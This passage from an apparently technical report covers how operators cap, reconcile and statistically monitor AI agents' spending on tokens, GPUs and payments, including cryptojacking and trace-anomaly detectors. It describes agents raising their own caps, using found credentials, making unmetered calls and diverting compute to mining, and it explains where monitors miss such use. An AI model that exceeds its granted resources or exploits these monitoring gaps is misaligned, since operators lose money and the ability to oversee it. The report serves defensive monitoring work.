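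Each subtask receives its budget once, and the agent gets no more if it retries, restarts or renames the subtask. Simpler designs give each attempt a new budget, so an endless loop can run forever without exceeding its limits.

The budget has to be larger than the subtask's expected consumption because each call must reserve the most tokens it might use. Suppose a subtask makes three calls that each use 5,000 tokens but might use up to 12,000. It consumes 15,000 tokens in total, but before the third call it has used 10,000 and must reserve another 12,000, so it needs a budget of at least 22,000. The Host calculates this requirement for a set of harmless training runs and picks a figure near the top of the range. It then takes either that figure or the maximum token use of the subtask's first call, whichever is larger, and can add a margin. This is a sensible way to set a cap, but the cap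 isn't guaranteed to suit a subtask unlike those in the training runs.

At the start, the Host sets aside part of the total budget as a recovery pool. If a subtask uses up its budget or gets caught in a loop, the Host stops it and can use the pool to resume it from the last verified point. All subtasks share one pool and one limit on the number of attempts, and nothing refills either.

The researchers tested the design on simulated customer-service tasks in which tools returned hostile content. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but none of the budget controls. These are the results at the highest attack intensity for one of the two models, Qwen3.8-Flash:

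| Attack | Tokens per task without controls | Tokens per task with controls | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 percentage points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The controls worked very well against large tool results but made little difference against false errors, which had not raised consumption much. Without any attack, they changed total consumption by less than 2 per cent on both models and did not lower the overall success rate. But the comparison agent had no token cap, so the test can't show how much of the saving a simple cap on the whole task would have achieved.

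Agents completed far more tasks with the recovery pool than without it. Across all intensities of the padding attack, the completion rates were 58 per cent with the pool and 21 per cent without it. For large tool results the rates were 64 and 23 per cent, and for false errors they were 55 and 31 per cent. A hard stop alone would have limited the cost but left most of the work unfinished, which is the outcome some attackers want.

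This approach suits tasks whose parts are known in advance and leave a record in a database. The coding agent's job is harder to fit into it because, although the Host could verify that a training job had finished or that a file existed, no database records whether the stories have improved.

### Cards, wallets and signed mandates

The cap also has to cover money that never passes through a model gateway, such as GPU rent, flights and subscriptions.

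Cloud and model providers let customers set a spending limit for an account or a workspace. Khan considers these limits stronger than any control in the customer's own software, because no code on the customer's side can bypass them. But they are coarse. A $1,500 limit on an account shared by three coding agents won't stop one of them from spending $1,200, and it can't cover what the agents spend with other companies.

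A prepaid wallet or a payment card with its own limit can cover several sellers at once. ATXP, a wallet service for agents, returns the web's standard "payment required" code when the wallet is empty. Khan points out that this cannot stop a request already under way from overspending. Spending limits can also fail when a service bills afterwards. If the engineer gives the agent a card with a 500-dollar limit and the agent rents GPUs worth 640 dollars before the invoice arrives, the card will decline the payment but the company will still owe the money.

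Card and wallet limits also don't restrict what the agent may buy, but a signed payment mandate can. The user states the terms, such as "one return flight to Tokyo, at most 1,500 dollars, before Friday", and signs them with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold. The seller or the payment company then compares the purchase with the terms and verifies the signature. If the agent changes 1,500 to 2,500, the signature no longer matches. The Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to give such mandates a common format.

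A mandate lets the seller see part of the grant, which a plain card number would not reveal. It also gives the user evidence of what they agreed to. But a signature does not stop an agent from presenting the same mandate to two airlines at once. To prevent that, somebody has to keep a record of which mandates have been used and update it in one uninterruptible step. This is another form of the race between the three sub-agents. A broadly worded mandate can also permit purchases the user did not intend. For example, "Computing services up to 500 dollars" would permit a second GPU for an unrelated model.

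### Who may raise the cap

All these controls depend on a spending limit, so anyone who can change the limit can defeat them. If the coding agent can open the settings page and raise its cap from $500 to $5,000, the gateway will keep checking every call, but against the new limit. The agent could do this because of a prompt injection or because it is trying too hard to meet its Friday deadline.

*Bounded Autonomy* assumes that the agent cannot alter the ledger, the budget rules or the list of subtasks, and its guarantees apply only if that assumption holds. Khan's program has a similar weak point. The Rust compiler prevents an agent's code from copying a budget, but any code with access to the function that creates budgets can make a new one. Khan restricts that function to a short list of approved files, which people can inspect. *Agent libOS* charges each expense to the sub-agent and to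 every agent above it, so an agent cannot increase its budget by starting more sub-agents.

An engineer who is authorised to run an agent should also be unable to raise its spending cap, though this is less obvious because the engineer may have good reasons to want a larger budget. An agent that works in the engineer's browser or with the engineer's credentials can usually do whatever the engineer can. If the engineer's account can change the cap, the agent may well be able to change it too, and so could a thief who had stolen the password. An engineer in a hurry might also set the cap so high that it no longer restricts anything.

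The right to change a cap should therefore belong to a separate account that neither the agent nor its everyday user can access, such as one belonging to a budget holder in another team. The log should record each change as a new version of the grant, with the name of the person who approved it. The drawback is that an agent that reaches its limit at 2 a.m. may have to wait until the budget holder is awake. The budget holder can reduce such delays by approving a small, single-use reserve in advance, similar to the recovery pool.

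Protecting the number is not enough if the agent can spend without touching the balance, as it did in the RSIGym case.

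## How does comparing separate records reveal unlogged use?

An agent that goes around the gateway leaves no entry in the gateway's log, but whoever supplied the model or the computer usually keeps a record too. Reconciliation means comparing two such records to find consumption that appears in only one of them, much as an accountant checks a company's books against its bank statements. For paid model calls, the calculation is

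unexplained use = provider's bill − priced gateway entries − known adjustments.

The priced gateway entries are the calls the gateway logged, valued at the provider's prices. Known adjustments are differences the operator has already accounted for, such as a test an employee ran outside the gateway.

### Tracing 25 dollars

Suppose the engineer's team sends all its agents' model calls through one gateway. In September the gateway logged calls worth $618, but the provider's bill was $655, which is $37 more. In earlier months, small differences in timing and pricing came to about 2 per cent of logged spending, or $12 here. That leaves about $25 to trace.

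The team first breaks down both records by key:

| Key | Provider's bill | Gateway log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway's own key | $630 | $618 | $12 |
| A key created for a trial in May | $25 | $0 | $25 |

The $12 is the usual discrepancy. The $25 needs an explanation, because every call should have used the gateway's key. A breakdown by model and hour shows that all $25 was spent on the large commercial model between 1 and 3 a.m. on 17 September, when only one agent was running. The team can therefore read two hours of that agent's trace rather than a month of traces from every agent. If the agent found the May key in a settings file, its trace should contain the command that opened the file. If the command isn't there, somebody else may have the key. The team should revoke the key either way.

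The team should set a separate tolerance for each key. A tolerance of 2 per cent on the total would hide any misuse below $12, or below $1,200 on a bill a hundred times larger. The May key should have had no charges, so its tolerance is zero.

This tracing requires a detailed bill. OpenAI's *Usage* documentation describes separate usage and cost figures, which may not match exactly because OpenAI records them differently. It recommends the cost figures for financial purposes because they match the invoice. Enterprise invoices issued from 1 April 2026 no longer include detailed API costs, so OpenAI tells those customers to export the details. Without that export, a team could calculate the $37 from the invoice but couldn't trace it.

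The operator's own log may also lack the data used in the formula. Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging* describes an audit log for advertising agents that records each change an agent makes, but not how many tokens it used. One agency using the log estimates the cost from licence fees, token spending and staff time. This estimate may be accurate enough to judge whether the agents are worth having, but it could easily miss a $25 discrepancy.

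A gateway can also stop logging altogether. The data company Snowflake sells a gateway that records each request with its user and cost, but records nothing if an administrator switches logging off. Comparing the log with billing records would expose this quickly, because the charges would continue while the log stayed empty.

### Innocent differences

Most gaps have ordinary causes, and some of them make the bill smaller than the log:

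| Cause | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A user cancels a reply halfway | The bill is higher if the final token count never reaches the gateway | Look for log entries without a final count |
| Software repeats a failed request | The bill is higher if the gateway logs both attempts as one | Compare the number of requests as well as the cost |
| The provider discounts cached input (text it has processed recently) | The bill is lower if the gateway applies the full price | Price cached tokens separately |
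| Charges arrive late | The bill is too low at first and catches up later | Repeat the comparison after a few days |
| The two records use different time zones | Charges move from one day to another | Convert all times to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) |

Mispriced cached input can hide unauthorised use. Suppose the agents send 4 million input tokens, 3 million of them cached, and the provider charges $5 per million for new input and $0.50 per million for cached input. The provider bills $6.50, but a gateway that prices all input at the full rate logs $20. The log is $13.50 too high, so $13.50 of unlogged, unauthorised calls on the same account would make the totals equal. The operator therefore has to correct known pricing errors before applying a tolerance.

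The correction is easy to get wrong. In *Realtime API cost mismatch between the bill and the calculated cost*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer adds up the costs of input, cached input and output tokens at their separate prices but cannot match the bill. If the input count already includes cached tokens, the formula charges for them twice, which may explain the mismatch.

Time zones matter most when the operator traces a gap by day or hour. Another forum post, *How to reconcile token usage?*, concerns daily usage figures that start at midnight UTC, which is late afternoon the previous day in California. The provider would record an evening's work there under the next day's date.

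Employees can also cause a gap without doing anything wrong. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* explains that calls from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, count towards the same account as calls from a company's software. Those calls would be on the bill but not in the gateway's log.

Some differences between records remain unexplained even after a complaint. In *Token usage/billing way higher than what the API reports*, a customer describes making three requests in a day. The API's replies listed 28,995 input tokens and 59,813 output tokens, but the dashboard and billing showed about two and a half times as many. The customer says OpenAI's support staff confirmed the discrepancy but didn't explain it. This account is unverified, but it is a good reason not to accuse an agent based on a total alone.

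### Rules that ignore the amount

Comparing amounts is a poor way to find very small uses. The 15 unmetered requests in the RSIGym case cost six cents, about one two-hundredth of the $12 tolerance above. A membership rule can find them because it ignores cost and checks whether a record contains a model, destination or credential that the grant does not list, so even a single request can violate it.

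In that case, a rule allowing the credentials used to run the agent to incur charges only for Opus 5 would have flagged the first request to any other model. Meng and colleagues did not test such a rule. It would have required a bill or network log that identified the model.

The rule would have missed the agent if every request had gone to Opus 5, since charges for that model were normal on the account. The operator could cover this case by adding a rule that only the harness may use the credential. An operating-system log can show which program opened each connection, so the operator could detect a script that contacts the model provider directly, even if it uses the permitted model.

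Membership rules need a specific list. Snowflake's gateway lets an administrator either name the permitted models or enter an asterisk to permit every model available to the account. The asterisk saves work when new models appear, but it leaves no available model outside the list. A list of names raises a false alarm whenever the team adopts a new model before anyone has updated the grant. Such alarms are usually quick to resolve. Somebody with authority over the grant either adds the model to the list or investigates.

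### Scheduled jobs and GPU readings

A company that runs its own GPUs receives no bill for each job, so it has to compare another pair of records. One is the job list kept by the scheduler, the program that assigns approved work to machines. This list shows what should have been running and when. The other comes from the machines, which can report how busy each GPU was, how much power it drew, which programs ran and which outside addresses they contacted.

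Suppose the scheduler assigned a GPU to the coding agent from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., but the GPU drew 600 watts until 11 p.m. No job accounts for the last six hours, which would cost $18 at $3 an hour. The list of programs should show whether the approved job overran or the agent started something else.

This comparison is feasible on a large system. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) matched GPU readings to 75,703 jobs that ran in one month on Perlmutter, a US Department of Energy supercomputer. The study was about how well jobs used the hardware, but an auditor looking for unapproved work needs the same match.

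The auditor should use more than one reading, because a single reading can miss unauthorised use. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) describes a test on an Nvidia L40S GPU with a program that imitated cryptocurrency mining. The GPU's reported utilisation, a measure of how busy its processing units were, was zero, but its power draw was high and its clocks were running at maximum speed. A monitor that checked only utilisation would have classed the GPU as idle. The paper calls this combination uncharacteristic of any legitimate work, but the test covered only six kinds of activity on one model of GPU, too few to support such a broad claim.

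If the agent mines cryptocurrency during its own scheduled job, every hour of GPU use matches an approved job, so the auditor has to work out what kind of computing the GPU was doing. This was the case with ROME, whose GPUs were assigned to training.

### How well can detectors recognise diverted computing?

Most of the measured results concern cryptojacking, in which an intruder secretly mines cryptocurrency on someone else's machine. An AI agent that mines would place similar demands on the hardware, though none of the tests below used such an agent.

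The simplest detectors look for heavy, steady use. In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, Tanana (2024) built one that measures GPU load and memory on a Windows computer. It caught 8 of 10 mining configurations, missing two that varied their load between 60 and 90 per cent. It also flagged one of five legitimate programs, a benchmark that works the GPU as hard and as steadily as a miner. Tanana left open whether the method could find a miner running alongside AI training.

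A detector can instead look at what a program asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file or starting another program. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on sequences of these requests from Linux servers, using 123 samples of real mining malware. Its true-positive rates were about 92 and 98 per cent for two groups of malware. A simple rule that flagged any program using more than 10 per cent of the processor had rates of 74 and 68 per cent. The rule missed more partly because many miners limit their processor use to avoid attention.

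These results may not carry over to the coding agent's machine. The legitimate programs in Park and colleagues' tests were web and database servers, which behave very differently from model training. The first stage of their method, which picks out suspicious machines, was also trained and tested on different minutes of the same recordings. That test is easier than detecting an unfamiliar miner.

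Measurements from the main processor aren't enough to detect cryptocurrency mining that runs on a GPU. *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (2023) reports about 96 per cent accuracy with processor counters alone, but this method failed when the miner moved to the GPU. Adding GPU measurements raised accuracy to 99.86 per cent.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, study the case closest to the coding agent's. They tested whether a cloud company or regulator could tell that a GPU was training a model without seeing the model or its data. They took nine readings a second apart, including power, memory and clock speed, during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Besides training, the runs included running finished models, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

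The classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training and mistook 3.06 per cent of other work for training. It relies partly on energy use, because training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only running the model on it. The method was much weaker when the people disguising the training could study an earlier version of the classifier. The improved version then caught 43 to 87 per cent of the disguises it had not seen before.

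An operator who has approved a GPU only for running a finished model could use this classifier to look for hidden training. If the GPU is approved for training, the operator would instead look for anything that the classifier does not recognise as training. On the published figures, about 1 per cent of training would then cause a false alarm, and about 3 per cent of other work would go undetected. But Rahman and Tajdari tested training disguised as other work, not mining disguised as training. The classifier also cannot tell whether the agent is training the story-writing model or an unrelated one, since both are training.

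The readings also have to be genuine. An agent with full control of the machine could falsify them, so Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on hardware that protects the readings. A sensor outside the computer avoids this problem. Tanana describes MagTracer, which detects the magnetic field of a mining GPU. It caught over 98 per cent of mining on 14 GPU models, with a false alarm rate below 0.7 per cent. An intruder cannot alter its readings remotely, but somebody has to install and connect a sensor for each machine.

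Outbound connections can also reveal mining. Most miners work through a pool, a server that hands out calculations and collects the results. They exchange messages with it for hours, in a regular pattern of sizes and intervals that is visible even when the contents are encrypted. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used this pattern to monitor a university network for ten months. The system flagged suspicious connections and contacted some of the servers to check whether they behaved like mining pools. It found connections to 105 pools, 17.6 per cent of them encrypted, and automatically removed over 99.3 per cent of its false alarms. Nobody knows how many miners it missed, because there was no complete list of the miners on the network.

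A university needs a detector of this kind because it can't list every address its students may visit. An operator can often list the few addresses a training job needs, such as the store that holds its data. A rule that flags any address not on that list would then catch a connection to a mining pool without having to recognise mining.

High detection rates in this field warrant some scepticism. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, point out that no public dataset records cryptojacking in real cloud systems, so they tested six common methods on two older collections of network attacks. On one, accuracy was above 99.5 per cent when the test contained only familiar types of attack. When the test included new types, accuracy was 77 to 80 per cent and the methods caught only 61 to 68 per cent of attacks. On the other,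 one method's near-perfect score came largely from the timestamps, because the attacks had been recorded in separate blocks of time.

Chakravorty and Elsayed also warn that miners imitate legitimate heavy work such as model training and data analysis. This makes mining hardest to detect on machines that agents use for training. On those machines, the commands in the trace and the list of outside connections are likely to be better evidence than GPU load.

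### Late bills and other people's accounts

Reconciliation can't begin until both records are available. Apidog, a developer software company, says OpenAI's usage figures appear tens of minutes to a few hours after the calls. Snowflake's budget checks can lag by up to 6.5 hours, or by an hour with a faster option. The agent in Mandiant's case spent about $50,000 in less than an hour, so it could have finished before any charges appeared. Network logs can be available much sooner, which is another advantage of checking destinations.

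The two sides of the formula may also not be independent, because, as Khan notes, cost-tracking tools generally accept the provider's token counts without checking them. If the provider counts 60,000 tokens in a reply that contains 50,000, the error appears in both the log and the bill, so the difference between them is zero. An operator can recount the tokens in the visible text of a few replies, but not those in any hidden reasoning.

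The formula also misses a charge to an account outside the comparison. In the RSIGym case, that account still belonged to the researchers, so they could have found the charges by comparing its bill with the calls the harness had made. An operator should therefore reconcile every account the organisation pays for, including those of colleagues whose keys an agent might find.

If the charge goes to a stranger's account, as in the test-currency case, the operator has no bill to compare. To find this use, the operator needs the agent's trace or a network log showing a service not listed in the grant. The network log can also fail if the agent uses a permitted service with someone else's credential, because the destination will look normal.

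The account's owner may be the only party with a bill that shows the loss. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in on its systems before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's agents. An owner who notices strange charges can usually supply the time, the amount and the address the requests came from. The operator can then search its network log for the same time and destination to find the agent run that made the connection. For this to work, the operator needs a contact address that outsiders can find and staff who will check a stranger's report, even of a six-cent charge.

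## Can abnormal consumption be found statistically?

Misuse that stays within the budget and appears in every record may still make a run unusually expensive. If the coding agent uses $60 of its GPU time on an unrelated model, reconciliation won't reveal it, because the log and the bill agree. But if similar runs usually cost $300 and this one cost $360, the operator has a reason to look at it. The extra $60 stands out only if the costs of legitimate runs vary little, and they often vary by far more than that.

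### A baseline for each kind of task

A baseline is the distribution of consumption in earlier legitimate runs of the same kind of task. To build one, the operator takes each past run's total from the log, groups runs that should use similar amounts, and calculates a typical value and a spread for each group.

The hard part of setting a baseline is grouping tasks that should use similar numbers of tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, so almost any usage would look normal against a baseline that mixed the two. Human estimates of difficulty don't help much. Of the problems that experts thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7 per cent used more tokens than the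 average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts were no better. They were consistently too low and correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best).

A trial run of a task predicts its cost better than data from other tasks. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the model Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks, varying the task description and the thinking effort, a setting for how much the model reasons. Predictions of a task's cost from the other four tasks were typically off by 161 per cent. A single trial run of the task, costing 11 cents, reduced the typical error to 36 per cent.

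Even runs of the same task vary in cost. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the most expensive of four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. Smékal found that the spread grows almost in proportion to average cost, so if a $1 task typically varies by 30 cents, a $10 task will vary by about $3.

Operators should compare consumption on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, so an increase from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens counts the same as one from 1 million to 2 million. The logarithm also reduces the influence of a few enormous runs. In an agent competition described in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the median run used 54,000 tokens but the mean was 110,000, because the top tenth of runs accounted for 42.5 per cent of all tokens sent.

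### Seven runs and a robust score

Suppose the operator has records of seven runs of one task:

| Tokens | Natural logarithm | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.20 |
| 90,000 | 11.41 | 0.80 |
| 160,000 | 11.98 | 0.22 |
| 200,000 | 12.21 | 0 |
| 280,000 | 12.54 | 0.34 |
| 340,000 | 12.74 | 0.53 |
| 5,000,000 | 15.42 | 3.22 |

A robust score measures how far a run is from the middle of its group without letting extreme runs distort the yardstick:

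score = (ln *x* − *m*) / (1.4826 × MAD).

*x* is the run's consumption and *m* is the median of the logarithms. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the distances in the last column. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the logarithms follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

From smallest to largest, the distances are 0, 0.22, 0.34, 0.53, 0.80, 1.20 and 3.22, so the MAD is 0.53. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 0.79, so the last run scores 3.22 / 0.79, or about 4.1, and would trigger an alarm set at three.

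If the score were calculated from the mean and standard deviation, the same run would score only 2.1, because its own consumption raises both. In a group of ten or fewer runs, no run can be more than three standard deviations from a mean that includes it, however much it consumed.

### A run at five times the median

Robust scoring doesn't help when the legitimate runs themselves vary widely. Suppose a longer record gives a median of 200,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logarithmic scale. An alarm at three deviations then sounds at

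200,000 × e^(3 × 0.8) ≈ 2.2 million tokens.

A run that uses 1 million tokens, five times the median, scores only 2.0 deviations and doesn't trigger an alarm set at three, even though four-fifths of its tokens could have gone to something other than the task. The operator could lower the threshold to 1 million tokens, but then about one legitimate run in 45 would trigger the alarm, compared with one in 740 at three deviations. Because misuse is rare, most alarms would be false.

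The figure of 0.8 is invented, but it falls between two values from real runs:

| Source of the spread | Log standard deviation | Alarm at three deviations, for a median of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one task, with the same description and effort (Smékal) | 0.29 | 480,000 tokens |
| Invented example | 0.8 | 2.2 million tokens |
| Mixed tasks and strategies (AssetOpsBench competition) | About 1.2 | About 7 million tokens |

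The last value is an estimate from the competition's mean and median, and assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed. Comparing the rows shows that a narrow baseline makes unusual consumption easier to detect. With Smékal's spread, the run at five times the median would score 5.5 and set off the alarm. But an operator can build such a baseline only for a task that agents do repeatedly, and the engineer may need a story-writing model only once.

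Even when an alarm correctly flags abnormal consumption, the agent is often struggling with its task rather than misusing resources. Bai and colleagues found that an agent's most expensive attempts at a problem involved much more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that, for one combination of model and harness on software tasks, the most expensive 5 per cent of runs consumed about 83 per cent of the tokens, and failed attempts accounted for almost all of that combination's use. An alarm on total consumption is therefore good at finding runaway use, but an auditor has to read the trace to know whether a flagged run was unauthorised.

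### Adding up small excesses

A moderate excess that no single run reveals may show up over many runs. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM rule. For agents, the operator would keep a running total *S*, starting at zero, and update it after each run:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*).

Here *z*ₜ is the score of run *t*, and *k* is an allowance that pulls the total *S* back towards zero when runs are normal. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. With *k* = 0.25, four runs scoring 0.6, 0.9, −0.4 and 1.1 give totals of 0.35, 1.00, 0.35 and 1.20.

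The usual choice for *k* is half the shift that the operator wants to detect. With a spread of 0.8, a 50 per cent excess raises the average score by ln 1.5 / 0.8, or about 0.5, so *k* should be 0.25. If *h* is 8, CUSUM will raise a false alarm about once in 740 legitimate runs, as often as the three-deviation alarm does. By a standard approximation, CUSUM would detect the excess after about 28 runs on average. The three-deviation alarm would take about 160.

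A 10 per cent excess is much harder to detect because it shifts the average score by only 0.12. The number of runs needed for a reliable answer is

*n* = ((2.33 + 1.28) × 0.8 / ln 1.1)² ≈ 920.

The 2.33 corresponds to a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, and the 1.28 to a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real excess (the test's power). The calculation assumes that the logarithms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of exactly 0.8, that runs are independent, and that every run has the same 10 per cent excess. It also assumes that the operator tests only once, after the last run, and already knows the true baseline.

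That last assumption is the least realistic. If the operator estimates the baseline from earlier runs, it needs about 1,830 of them and the same number of new ones. With fewer than about 920 earlier runs, the baseline would be too uncertain for any number of new runs to be enough.

CUSUM can respond sooner if the operator accepts more false alarms. If tuned for a 10 per cent excess, with one false alarm in 740 legitimate runs, it would detect that excess after about 175 runs on average. But over 920 legitimate runs it would probably raise at least one false alarm, whereas the fixed test has a 1 per cent chance of raising one.

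If legitimate work costs $400 a run and the agent diverts another $40 each time, the loss reaches $36,800 by run 920. A team that runs the agent once a week would take almost 18 years to complete 920 runs, while a company with 1,000 similar runs a day would take less than a day. This kind of detection therefore suits large operators with repetitive work.

### Same assignments, thirteen times the spending

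The RSIGym experiment shows how much legitimate spending depends on the model. In the main results, Meng and colleagues gave six agents the same five assignments, with $500 for each, or $2,500 in total. The table lists what each agent spent on the platform's services and its robust score against a baseline made from all six:

| Agent | Total spending | Robust score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,083.50 | 0.9 |
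| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910.39 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,342.53 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,095.60 | −0.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $861.75 | −0.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $161.73 | −3.4 |

The highest total is about thirteen times the lowest. There is no sign that misuse caused the difference, since all the submitted systems passed the audits after the runs and the results exclude the run with the unmetered requests. The GPT agents chose to stop early, which explains part of the difference. Each spent 9 to 12 hours on research across the five assignments, while the Claude agents each spent 24 to 37.

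A shared baseline would fail in both directions here. With a threshold of three deviations, it would flag only GPT-6 Sol, for spending too little. It would flag overspending only at about $7,100, which no agent could reach with $2,500. GPT-6 Sol could have diverted more than $1,000 and would then have looked like the most typical agent in the group. Six totals are too few for a real baseline, but more runs of the same six models wouldn't remove the differences between them.

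The operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each model, and for each harness as well. *When Agents Fail* found that changing only the harness could alter token use more than tenfold. The most economical harness also differed between models and benchmarks, so the operator can't correct for it with a fixed conversion factor. The size of the budget may matter too. On one assignment, a set of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 spent $440.11 with a budget of $500 and $868.65 with a budget of $1,000, though this compares only one run at each budget.

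Dividing runs by model, harness and kind of task leaves fewer in each group. With four models, three harnesses and ten kinds of task, an operator would have 120 baselines. Detecting a 10 per cent excess in every group would take about 110,000 new runs in total, even if the baselines were already known.

### The order and content of tool calls

Two runs with the same total consumption can contain very different actions, so some detectors examine the sequence of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns normal sequences from a gateway's record of tool inputs, outputs and call order.

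One of the test agents in TraceAegis helps patients prepare for a clinic visit. It looks up symptom keywords, asks for a recommended department, and fetches that department's checklist. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels by where they occur in past runs, and puts tools whose order can be swapped on the same level. If a patient needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. TraceAegis therefore splits the run into two short units, one for each department, so it doesn't have to learn every possible combination.

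A language model then summarises what normally leads to each unit. For example, past runs might show that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. In a new run, TraceAegis first checks whether each unit has occurred before. If it has, the language model checks whether the usual conditions hold. A run that fetches a checklist before looking up the symptoms fails the first check, and one that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry fails the second.

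Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half the abnormal traces contained new sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3 per cent of abnormal traces for the clinic and 93.3 per cent for purchasing. The same model without TraceAegis caught 77.7 and 75.7 per cent. The published figures imply that TraceAegis also flagged about 3 and 7 per cent of normal traces.

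In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in software. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences, including runs in which the agent wrote its report before the check it was supposed to cover. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this exercise.

None of these tests measured resource misuse. The abnormal traces involved searches for sensitive files, malicious scripts, wrong departments and purchase requests sent to the wrong division, but none involved using more resources than had been granted. The method might detect some misuse, such as a request to write stories through a tool previously used only to grade them. But the test agents followed fixed workflows and averaged fewer than ten calls in a normal run. A coding agent may make thousands of calls in an order that changes with every problem, so many harmless sequences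 would be new.

The detector in *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject because its test set includes waste. The researchers took over 31,000 good traces and made a faulty copy of each. About a third of the copies contain a mistake that makes the task fail, another third contain loops or detours, and in the rest the agent carries on when the task is finished or impossible. A small language model trained on these pairs caught 82.5 per cent of the faulty traces (recall), and 82.9 per cent of its alarms were correct (precision). It correctly identified and explained the faulty step in 53.8 per cent of cases.

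Loops and needless continuation are typical of runaway use, but all of these faults can also occur during authorised use. The test contains no stolen keys, exceeded budgets or unrelated jobs. Such a detector might rate a run highly even if the agent used it to train an unrelated model, provided it did so efficiently.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much a detector can learn without reading the content of tool calls. Zavrak represented each session as a provenance graph, which shows where information came from and where it went. Each point is a tool call, and lines connect consecutive calls and calls where one's output reappears in another's input. The main test used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions.

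Zavrak measured the probability that the detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random normal one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The detector achieved 0.640 when given only the tool names, a fingerprint of the inputs and the length of the replies, and 0.917 when given the text of the inputs and replies. A simpler method that used the same text but ignored the graph achieved 0.975, while flagging about 7 per cent of normal sessions.

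The text mattered so much because the attackers mostly changed the tools' inputs and outputs, not which tools the agent called. The same is true of some resource misuse, such as using the grading key for writing. However, Zavrak's attacks did not include resource misuse, and small changes were hard to detect even with the text. When attackers changed only the inputs, for example by swapping one file path for another, the graph-based detector caught 36.8 per cent of attacks.

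A provenance graph might be more useful for finding misuse of a channel. If the coding agent reads a cloud key in a colleague's settings file and then uses it to rent a GPU, the graph would link the two calls. An auditor could look for any payment or rental whose credential came from a tool's output and not from the grant. This needs no baseline, but the logger must fingerprint the key in both places. No published test shows how often a real log would preserve the link.

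Operators who test such detectors on their own logs should use test tasks that don't appear in the training data. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both, the score without text rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the detector could memorise which tools belonged to which task. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise one model's writing style, since all the attacked sessions came from that model and the normal ones came from eight.

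### When normal consumption changes

A baseline describes past consumption, so a legitimate change can suddenly make it wrong. On the same RSIGym assignments, GPT-6.1 Sol consumed 5.3 times as much as its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol. With the invented spread of 0.8, most runs after such an update would still not trigger the three-deviation alarm, but CUSUM would raise an alarm within about six runs. That alarm would correctly indicate a change in consumption, but it couldn't distinguish an update from misuse.

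Smaller changes also affect costs. Smékal found that cutting a detailed task description down to a short user story raised costs by 29.7 per cent on average, and by 115 per cent on one task. Moving from the lowest to the highest thinking effort raised the average cost from about 12 to 56 cents. Shortening a prompt could therefore change consumption more than an agent diverting a tenth of its budget would.

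The log should record the version of the model, harness and prompt for every run, so that the operator can start a new baseline when any of them changes. Instead of waiting for hundreds of new runs, the operator can repeat a few reference tasks just before and just after the update. If the reference tasks use twice as many resources afterwards, a similar rise in ordinary work is probably harmless. If they use the same amount, the update probably doesn't explain the rise.

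A baseline can also contain misuse from the beginning. Using the median reduces the effect of this misuse but does not remove it. If misuse caused extremely high consumption in a tenth of the runs in the invented example, the median would be about 12 per cent higher than the median of the legitimate runs, which is enough to hide a steady 10 per cent excess. If the agent diverts resources in every run from the first day, the diversion becomes part of the baseline and no score will detect it.

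Contamination lasts longer in TraceAegis because its rules for learning sequences never discard a relationship once found. If one trace in the history contains an unauthorised sequence, later legitimate runs won't remove it, so the operator would have to delete the trace and rebuild the model. Someone should therefore check at least a random sample of the runs that go into a baseline against the grant.

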